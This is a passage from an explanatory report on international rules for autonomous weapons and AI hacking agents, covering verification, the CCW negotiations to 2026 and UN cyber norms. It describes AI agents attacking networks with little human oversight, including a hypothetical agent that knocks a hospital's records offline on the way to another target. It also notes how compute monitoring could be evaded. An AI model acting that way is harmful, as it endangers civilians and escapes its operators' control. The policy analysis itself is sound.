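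The mine ban is still the most realistic model for the near future. States could report which of their weapons have an autonomous mode and what limits they place on its use, and an independent monitor could collect evidence of strikes. The monitor would often be unable to tell whether a person had chosen the target, but it could catch a state using a type of weapon it had not reported.

Some agreements, such as the bans on blinding lasers and on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, have lasted without compliance measures. Scharre and Lamberth think states keep to such limits mainly because they fear enemies would respond in kind and because most banned weapons are not especially useful. Autonomous weapons may be very useful, so governments will probably want better evidence of compliance before giving them up. Altmann adds that some states have called past arms control treaties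 unverifiable to avoid opposing them openly.

### What the Geneva texts require

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS left each state to check itself. It required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken humanitarian law. Because these mechanisms were internal, a government could investigate its own strike, report to itself and publish nothing.

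The draft also encouraged states to voluntarily exchange their practices on legal reviews of new weapons. States could withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets. A defence ministry could explain how it organises its reviews without revealing what it had concluded about any weapon.

An investigator could in principle check the draft's limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. But the text contained no figures and did not require states to disclose the limits they had set. It also let states keep a minimum quantity of otherwise prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures, but did not assign anyone to count them.

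The final report of September 2026 does not appear to go further. When the chair listed its main elements at a preparatory meeting, he included measures on responsibility and accountability but did not mention inspections, reports to other states or a treaty body (United Nations transcript). On the last day of the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegations to keep a provision that the weapons be traceable. This could help verification, because a traceable weapon might leave investigators some record of why it attacked.

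Türkiye also put a reservation on record that day, saying nobody should read the report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye has a commercial interest in this, since a Turkish company makes the Kargu-2. But many governments would probably object to handing over code, whether or not they said so.

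The reservation would do little damage to Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which needs records of attacks but not the weapon's code. It would be a bigger problem for a ban on weapons that target people, because inspectors would want to know what the recognition software had learned to look for, and the training data would be the most direct evidence. They could instead test the software on their own images without seeing the code, but the state could still replace the software afterwards.

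### Why a state cannot show its exploits

A state can let inspectors count its missiles without disabling them, but an exploit loses value once the target knows about it. A rival that sees the exploit can repair its own computers, warn the software's maker or use the exploit in its own attacks. Old exploits do keep working on machines that nobody updates, as EternalBlue did, but a well-run military network is the target most likely to be patched quickly.

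Inspectors also could not confirm that a state had shown them everything. If it disclosed 40 exploits, it could still have a 41st hidden on a memory card. The state could not prove that it had destroyed an exploit either, because it could have kept other copies.

In *ExTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) proposed a more modest system that would let states discover which software flaws they have both secretly found, without showing each other the rest of the flaws they know about. They assume that several states have found some of the same flaws. A flaw that a rival also knows is less useful as a weapon and more dangerous to leave open at home, so both states have a reason to get it fixed.

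Each state describes each flaw in a standard form that gives the affected software, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function. A program turns the description into a hash. In an early version, the states stored these hashes in a shared ledger. This was insecure because a state could write out thousands of plausible descriptions, hash them and look for matches in its own copy of the ledger without anyone noticing.

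The final version uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together while keeping their inputs secret. Suppose state A knows flaws 1, 2 and 3, state B knows 3 and 4, and state C knows only 5. A and B each learn that another state knows flaw 3, but not which one. C learns only that no other state knows flaw 5. Each state fills the empty places in its list with random entries to hide the size of its stockpile.

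The calculation is practical for small groups of states. Reinhold and colleagues estimated that it would take about half an hour for five states with up to 500 flaws each, and about eight hours for 15 states with up to 1,000 each. They based these estimates on a test calculation of similar size, not on real stockpiles.

The system finds a match only if experts in different countries describe the same flaw in the same way, so even a slightly different choice of category would make it miss one. Reinhold and colleagues accept missed matches but not false matches, because a state might give up a valuable exploit for nothing. They also acknowledge that states could collude to manipulate the results. A single state could also enter a guess and learn from the result whether anyone else knew of that flaw.

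ExTRUST could not enforce a limit on stockpiles, because a state could leave out its best exploits and would not have to disclose the ones that matched. AI might still make it more useful, because states that use similar models to search the same software will probably find many of the same flaws. But the models would also refill the stockpiles quickly.

### What attribution can prove

States have no stockpile to inspect, so they mostly have to look for violations after an attack. Investigators then have to establish who carried it out, which is called attribution. They may trace an intrusion to a particular computer, then to the group that controlled it, and finally to a government that directed the group. The evidence usually gets weaker at each step, because the computer may belong to another victim and the group may work for several clients.

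To work out who carried out a cyberattack, investigators look at the code, the servers the attackers used and the hours they worked. Attackers can fake some of this evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korean hackers, but researchers found that these were forged. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with the NotPetya cyberattack. Good attribution is therefore possible, but in this case criminal charges took more than two years.

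The best evidence of who carried out a hack may be secret. Dutch media reported in 2018 that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and watched its members through a security camera. Such evidence can convince a government and its close allies. Publishing it would show the hackers how they were caught, so other countries often have to take the accusation on trust.

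Even perfect attribution could prove only that a state had attacked a hospital, not whether a person had approved each step or the software had acted alone. The best evidence of human involvement is the record of the operators' instructions and the model's responses. Anthropic could estimate how often people stepped in during the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the record would have stayed on those machines.

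In principle, states could seal records of their hacking operations, as Gubrud and Altmann suggest for drone strikes. But after a strike on a bus, the treaty body knows what place and time to ask about. Many intrusions go unnoticed, and governments seldom admit to those that are discovered. A state that denies an operation will not produce a record of it. For hacking, a rule against certain effects, such as damage to hospitals, would be much easier to enforce than a rule requiring human approval.

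### Watching chips instead of weapons

Another option is to monitor the companies and computers that produce the most capable AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Baker and colleagues examined how states could check rules on computing at this scale, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent methods:

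- security features built into the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

A state would declare what it used its chips for, and inspectors would check that the declaration was true and included every large data centre. For example, they could use sensors to measure a data centre's power use and estimate from it how much computing the chips had done. They could then repeat parts of the declared work on a computer they trusted, to see whether the results matched and whether the declared work accounted for all the computing they had estimated.

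Much of the technology for checking limits does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round methods based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is cautiously optimistic about checking AI that needs enormous computing power, because the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures.

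But neither autonomous weapons nor hacking agents need computing on that scale once the model has been trained. A small computer in a drone can recognise a target. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British AI Security Institute's hardest test network at a median cost of $168. Baker and colleagues do not cover small-scale computing, partly because checking it would intrude on ordinary users, and they note that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

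Even in a monitored data centre, a hacking operation could be too small to notice. If the sensors could account for 99% of the work done by 100,000 chips, the remaining 1% would equal the full-time work of 1,000 chips, enough to run many AI agents. Testing the AI products that companies sell to the public would not help either, because a government preparing an attack would use a private copy.

Monitoring developers could support a different kind of rule, such as a requirement to test the hacking ability of every leading model before its wide release. Inspectors could check which model a company had trained and whether the company had tested it. Baker and colleagues think chip features and devices on the network might make it possible to track every use of a leading model by encrypting its weights so that only approved chips can run it. That would work only while the weights stayed on those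 chips. Open-weight models have followed the best closed ones within months, and anyone can run them on hardware that inspectors don't monitor.

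## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons, and why is there no treaty?

States have agreed on eleven general principles and on a list of elements that an international text about autonomous weapons might contain. In November 2026, they also agreed to write such a text by 2028. They have not agreed to make it legally binding. About two-thirds of the world's governments say they want a treaty, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, and its parties include the United States and Russia, which oppose new legal rules.

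### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the convention's parties asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch. In December 2016 the parties' five-yearly review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records.

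The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, and the parties endorsed them that November. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. States also agreed that they should consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and that they should not hamper peaceful technology. None of the principles bans a weapon or sets a specific limit, so governments with opposite aims could accept them all.

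States struggled to agree on even modest texts. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session in which Russia and the United States objected to calling human control and autonomy critical issues.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so Austria, which hoped for a treaty, and the United States, which hoped for guidelines, could both take part. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the wording "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing to other UN members (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

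The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, and in den Bosch held informal consultations between sessions. He introduced the rolling text, his draft of the elements, in the second session of 2024. A year later Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. More than 70 states had said the same by September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The parties' annual meeting did little to speed up the work. In November 2025 the parties met for 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, Reaching Critical Will reported.

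The group adopted its final report overnight on 4–5 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats had weakened several safeguards. At a preparatory meeting the next week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", according to a United Nations transcript. Germany said that "after a few nights rest" it thought the text was an excellent result, given how far apart governments had been.

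The report recommended that the review conference in November endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus what the group should do next, but it did not recommend negotiations.

### Who wanted what

Governments brought three main proposals for the new mandate to the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16–20 November 2026. The last row of the table shows the mandate they adopted.

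| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| The committee chair, from Peru | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year, 30 in all |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029; report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year, 20 in all |

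*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) identifies the seven countries as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements while negotiating rather than discuss them all again first. Panama had said in September that the parties should cut the group's meetings to five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

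Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, chaired the committee responsible for the subject. On 23 October he released a draft mandate that gave negotiators a year longer than the seven countries wanted, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Schialer made the proposal as chair, though people often call it Peru's. Peru's own statement in September asked more cautiously for a mandate that was "bold enough" to make progress and balanced enough to win broad support.

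In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text more easily as technology changed, and could apply it at once instead of waiting for governments to ratify it. It also said that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The American timetable weakens the argument about speed, because the first version of the non-binding text was due two years after the seven countries' draft protocol, although ratifying a protocol could easily take up those two years.

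Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm in war, and that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. Like Russia, the United States opposed a treaty, but it was willing to write detailed guidance and suggested splitting the group into subgroups for legal and technical questions.

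China said it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not say whether the rules should be binding. It can be more open to new rules than Russia because its proposed definition is so narrow that it would exclude nearly every weapon in use.

Britain, France and Germany took different positions in September, and none of them insisted on a treaty. France could support a mandate to negotiate but was ready to accept a different mandate if consensus required it. It thought experts still had work to do on testing and on legal reviews of modified systems. Germany spoke of "a meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. Britain mainly wanted to preserve the agreement the group had just reached. France and Germany also joined Belgium and Singapore in circulating a paper that listed the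 possible next steps, from continuing the same talks to a new protocol.

India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On the first day of the conference, Russia demanded a change to the rules of procedure that would stop observers such as the European Union from speaking, according to WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), a report by two Swiss journalists who attended. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and from Tuesday they discussed autonomous weapons in closed, informal meetings.

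The most detailed account of those meetings is by Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament and favours a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the wording through the week:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.
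2. By Thursday evening, square brackets surrounded all the operative parts of the plan, which meant that delegations had not agreed on them. Some wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was.
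4. During the night this became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument without that presumption.
5. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

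The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this. According to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), he said that some countries had opposed the word "negotiate" and finally accepted "elaborate". He did not name the countries, but Løvold names Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

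Supporters of a treaty had already given up the word "protocol" by then, hoping to win over both Russia and the United States. On Monday evening a Swiss diplomat, Reto Wollenmann, had shown colleagues a compromise that opened the way to negotiations and left the legal status of the result for later. The states ended up with something close to his formula, but it did not provide for negotiations.

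Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" did not rule out a treaty, though much of the reporting concentrated on that change. In 2019 Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. That committee, however, knew from the beginning that it was writing a convention. Dropping "protocol" was therefore a bigger loss for treaty supporters than dropping "negotiate", because the group can now do what the parties asked without producing a treaty.

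### What the new mandate leaves open

The best account of the result is a summary of the adopted final document in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. According to the summary, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) must write an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument must set out which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and how states should put them into practice. The group must also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed. Its report must recommend what form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

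The group will meet in Geneva on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will describe its progress to the parties on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will submit its report to their 2028 meeting.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the group must now write the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the elements from September as a starting point. But the group has only 20 days to write the whole instrument, after needing 30 for the elements, and the hardest questions are still unresolved. The mandate doesn't guarantee either of the bans the ICRC wants, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Thöni told AFP that the coming talks should establish which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, so bans could still be discussed.

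A single state can block a treaty by refusing the text in the group, by refusing to recommend that it be binding, or by objecting when the parties meet in 2028. It could also let a protocol pass and then not join it, since a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. By May 2026, for example, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The critics have the better case on substance, because the United States gave up three years of its proposed timetable but kept the possibility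 of a non-binding text, while the seven countries gave up both their deadline and the protocol.

### 98 states or 163?

Reports of the conference use several counts of support, and they measure different things.

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution that called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. All 193 UN members could vote. The quoted wording does not say that the instrument must be binding, so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote yes.

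The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which counted supporters halfway through the November conference. It is lower because fewer states belong to the CCW and because it includes only states that supported a binding instrument. Swissinfo's report, which Ziegler quotes, likewise says that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban.

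In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition also counts 130 countries that have ever expressed support for a treaty. That total can include states that have never joined the CCW or that said nothing in November. Of the three figures, 98 is the best guide to how many governments were ready to back a treaty in November. The coalition is not neutral, but Swissinfo's similar figure makes a large error unlikely.

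The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the votes in the First Committee.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
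| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW move on to negotiations |

The vote totals have hardly changed, although the requests became more demanding. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. These resolutions are recommendations, so they do not oblige any state to limit its weapons or the CCW to negotiate. Their practical effects have been a report in 2024 and two days of consultations in May 2025, which included states outside the CCW.

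### What consensus does to a text

States agreed on the mandate by consensus, which means that no state present objected to it. Newspapers could therefore report in November that 128 states had agreed, though some of those governments may not have wanted the mandate.

The rule favours whichever side would be content with no result. By Friday night the treaty's supporters risked leaving with no result after 13 years of talks, whereas Russia had said for months that it saw no need for new rules. Each concession made sense to supporters at the time because a weaker mandate still looked better than none. This also explains why so many of the cuts in both September and November came in the last hours.

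The need for consensus also encourages governments to choose ambiguous wording. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" let them keep talking for three years while they disagreed, and they used it again in November for the same reason. The convention's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

The rule can also protect high standards. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a CCW protocol that would have allowed armies to keep many cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. More than 50 states rejected it because most countries had already adopted a stricter treaty outside the CCW, and the proposal failed.

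There is also a diplomatic argument for patience. Wollenmann told WOZ that the talks are among the last on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together. The United States has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council, but its diplomats still come to the CCW. Their presence is valuable if they eventually accept limits, but so far it has mainly led to texts that they could accept because the limits had been removed.

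### A treaty made somewhere else

States have twice gone outside the CCW to write a stricter treaty. In 1996 the parties tightened the CCW's rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

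Norway did the same for cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled in 2006, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Both times, a group of committed governments set a deadline and accepted that the largest military powers might not join.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could follow this example or ask the General Assembly to convene a conference that decides by majority. The Assembly did so for nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted a ban in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

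A third route stays within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority of at least 65 agree, he must convene a conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots explains. The 98 states that backed a treaty in November would be enough if at least 65 of them are parties. No single state could then veto the start of negotiations, but one might still be able to veto the resulting protocol. The convention says that such a conference must adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

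In September, Singapore made the main objection to all these routes, which is that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states best able to build and use autonomous weapons did not join. Such a treaty could also put a country with a hostile neighbour at a disadvantage. If Japan joined a treaty that North Korea, Russia and China ignored, it would have to give up weapons that it might face in a war. South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums, and so did South Africa, which wants negotiations.

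Supporters of a treaty usually reply that it changes behaviour even among states that don't join, because it makes a weapon shameful to use and harder to sell. The United States' record partly supports this. It never joined the mine ban, but it has not used anti-personnel mines since 1991, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan. It never joined the cluster munitions treaty either, but the last American manufacturer of these weapons stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate and a lack of orders.

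The norms against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both weakened once a large war made the weapons useful again. Russia has used both heavily in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Five European countries near Russia have since left the mine ban. States outside the treaties seem to have followed the norms mainly when they had little need for the weapons.

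Autonomous weapons are a harder case than mines. Major armies regarded mines as fairly dispensable in 1997, but they expect autonomy to become central to how they fight. Shaming a state for using autonomous weapons also requires evidence, and the wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a person chose its target.

Even so, reputation seems to matter. The maker of the Kargu-2 changed its account of the drone's autonomy after the UN panel's report on Libya, though it may not have changed the drone itself. Russia and the United States could have let others negotiate a protocol and declined to join it. Instead they resisted it line by line, which suggests that they expected it to affect them even if they stayed out, perhaps through pressure from allies, buyers or courts.

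A treaty made outside the CCW would therefore probably mainly affect its own members and exports to them. That would be worthwhile, particularly if it reached countries that have not yet bought such weapons, but it would do little for people in Zaporizhzhia or Kyiv. Nothing in the new mandate prevents states from preparing such a treaty while the CCW group works until 2028. Løvold thinks that governments serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots had said in August that the choice of forum mattered less than getting started.

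### Voluntary promises

Governments have also made non-binding promises about military AI. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. It published a revised version of the declaration that November.

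| Text | What supporters promised | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, testing, training, and the ability to switch off systems that misbehave | 58 by late 2024, without Russia, China or India |
| REAIM, The Hague (2023) | To support responsible use and develop national policies | About 60, including the United States and China |
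| REAIM, Seoul (2024) | To keep people responsible and in control, and to assess risks | 61, including the United States but not China |
| REAIM, A Coruña (2026) | Twenty principles, including clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China |

These texts are broader than the Geneva talks because they cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence, but they are much weaker. None bans a weapon, limits where or how long one may operate, or gives anyone the right to check compliance. Some of the promises, such as legal reviews of new weapons, repeat what many of the supporting states are already required to do under Additional Protocol I.

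The Political Declaration may still be useful because it covers matters that defence ministries control directly, such as training and testing. A ministry can change its procurement rules without waiting for a diplomatic conference. But a government that breaks its promise faces only criticism, and outsiders would seldom find out.

The fall in support at A Coruña also weakens the American argument, made in November, that a non-binding instrument was the best way to govern autonomous weapons. The United States had itself declined to endorse one nine months earlier.

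## What have states agreed about hacking, and does it cover autonomous tools?

States have agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how they use computers and networks, and UN members have endorsed them several times. The norms apply to any technology, including AI agents. But some of the most important ones depend on what a government knew or intended, and a government may not know which systems its agent will attack. Treaties also require states to make hacking a crime, but these are aimed mainly at private offenders. None of these rules requires a person to supervise hacking software, and no international body is negotiating one that would.

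### The norms of 2015

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on norms for "information and communications technologies", the UN's term for computers and networks. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, in *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN*, describes the resulting framework as a "high-water mark" of cooperation on how states behave online.

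Five of the norms matter most for autonomous hacking:

- Critical infrastructure: a state should not conduct or knowingly support hacking that violates its international obligations and "intentionally damages" essential services or "otherwise impairs" them.
- Emergency response teams: a state should not harm the teams that deal with cyber incidents in other countries, or use its own teams to attack.
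- Territory: a state should not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts.
- Vulnerabilities: a state should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly and should share known remedies.
- Tools: a state should try to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools.

The other six mostly concern cooperation, human rights and help for states under attack.

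Words such as "knowingly" and "intentionally" fit AI agents less well than human hackers, who usually have some idea whose network they are in. An agent may choose a route its operators never considered. If it breaks into an emergency response team's computers on the way to another target, the government using it can say it neither knew about the break-in nor intended it.

Autonomous attacks could move too fast for the territory norm. In 2021 another UN expert group explained that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an attack from its territory once it knows about the attack, but need not monitor everything on its networks. An AI agent can work through a test network within hours, so an attack could be over before a warning reached the right office abroad. The UN launched a directory of national contact points in May 2024 to speed up such warnings. Russia wants to improve the directory,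 according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAIIS, a Russian information security association.

The norm on vulnerabilities does not require a government to report the flaws it finds itself, so an intelligence service could use AI to find hundreds and keep them all secret. Reporting more flaws may not help much if nobody can fix them. Switzerland warned on 20 July 2026 that AI models were overwhelming many software providers, particularly the maintainers of open-source projects, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

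### From a working group to a permanent forum

From 2021 to 2025 an open-ended working group, which all UN members could join, discussed the norms. Its mandate allowed it to develop the norms further and, "if necessary, to introduce changes to them", according to the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025). Russia cited the mandate when it argued for new, binding rules. The United States, the Netherlands, Canada and others wanted states to put the existing norms into practice first.

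The group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, after several cuts. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) compares the drafts:

- Negotiators removed a list of critical sectors. Russia had objected to naming sectors such as healthcare, energy and finance.
- They kept a warning about commercial hacking tools but dropped proposals for overseeing the market.
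- They shortened the paragraph on AI and quantum computing, though it still mentions large language models.
- They left a checklist of practical steps for implementing the norms to later discussions.

The report also set out how a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, would work. The forum covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with less expertise, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* (2026). All members meet once a year, and a conference will review the forum's work in 2030. Two smaller groups are due to hold their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA. One will discuss how new threats and technologies, which could include autonomous hacking, affect critical infrastructure.

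Like the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Global Mechanism works by consensus. In July, China objected even to letting the chair choose topics with broad support, saying this would turn consensus into "a certain kind of voting". States have also vetoed each other's experts. Estonia objected to a Russian security company that it said supported Russian cyber operations, and Italy complained that Russia had objected to four organisations it had consulted. Egypt warned that discussing threats without professional experts would be "a waste of time".

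### What governments said about AI in July

Delegations at the July plenary said AI finds vulnerabilities automatically, speeds up attacks and lets people with fewer resources carry them out, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). Only some mentioned autonomy. Switzerland spoke of "even autonomous cyber operations" and Greece of "autonomous cyber tools". Canada cited a joint warning by five countries' cyber agencies that leading AI models could find flaws, write exploits and run multi-stage attacks.

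Türkiye made the most specific suggestions. It asked the forum to consider shared risk assessments, voluntary norms for developing and releasing high-capacity models, responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities, information sharing about AI incidents, and closer coordination with other talks on AI.

Switzerland saw no need for new norms on AI, because the existing ones are not specific to any technology. This is a good argument for the effects of hacking, since a hospital that loses its records needs the same protection whether a person or an AI agent caused the loss. The argument is weaker for precautions before an attack, because the norms do not require a state to test its agent, restrict where it can go or be able to stop it.

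Türkiye's suggestion about access could also have a drawback. If only a few countries can use a powerful model, fewer people can attack with it, but the other countries cannot use it to repair their own systems. France warned of a divide between countries that have the best models and those that do not, and Algeria feared that the digital divide would become "a security divide".

### The agreements on crime and hacking tools

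The table sets out the main agreements beyond the UN norms.

| Agreement | Legal force | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it, once 40 have done so | 72 signatories at the October 2025 ceremony, including Russia, China and the EU but not the United States |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Binding on its parties | About 80, including the United States and most of Europe but not Russia or China |
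| Pall Mall code of practice (2025) | Voluntary | Just over 20 states at its launch |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (controls on intrusion software since 2013) | Not a treaty; members apply the controls through national law | 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China or Israel |

The two conventions require states to outlaw much the same intentional acts, such as entering a computer system without permission and damaging data. They also require states to help each other collect electronic evidence. Human rights groups opposed the UN convention because it extends this help to any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, a category that in some countries includes criticising the government. The UN convention is likely to take years to collect the 40 ratifications it needs.

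Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the market for commercial hacking tools, including spyware. Its code of practice covers how governments should regulate, buy and use these tools. France told the UN plenary on 21 July that negotiations on guidelines for the companies themselves were starting that week, according to the UN's transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Like the code, these guidelines will be voluntary. Brazil wanted such talks brought into the UN, and said "echo chambers" of like-minded countries would be less effective.

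Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on weapons and on technology with civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added systems and software that create, control or deliver "intrusion software" (roughly, code that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands). They did not control the intrusion software itself, and in 2017 they made exceptions so that researchers could share information about flaws and attacks. The controls also exempt software that anyone can freely obtain. Members decide by consensus, and disputes with Russia have blocked many updates since 2022, so a new entry for autonomous tools is unlikely.

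### A state's agent damages a hospital

Suppose that in peacetime an intelligence service sends a software agent to copy files from a foreign weapons laboratory. The agent gets in through a company that maintains computers for both the laboratory and a hospital, and it changes a setting, which takes the hospital's patient records offline.

The critical infrastructure norm is the closest fit, but the service could say it did not intend any damage. The hospital's government could reply that the norm also covers activity that "otherwise impairs" a service, and that this phrase contains no reference to intention. The wording allows both readings. Even if the state is responsible for its agent's conduct, the norm applies only if the operation violated the state's international obligations. Governments disagree about whether damage like this violates those obligations in peacetime.

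The cybercrime conventions would not help much. A prosecutor could charge the officers with breaking into the laboratory or the maintenance company, but their government would be very unlikely to hand them over. The prosecutor would have a harder time charging them for the damage to the hospital because the conventions require intent. The Pall Mall code would matter only if the service had bought the agent from a company.

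No international rule specifically required the service to keep the agent away from the maintenance company, watch it as it worked, or warn the hospital afterwards. In a war, the stricter rules protecting hospitals and civilians would also apply.

### Criminals download a model

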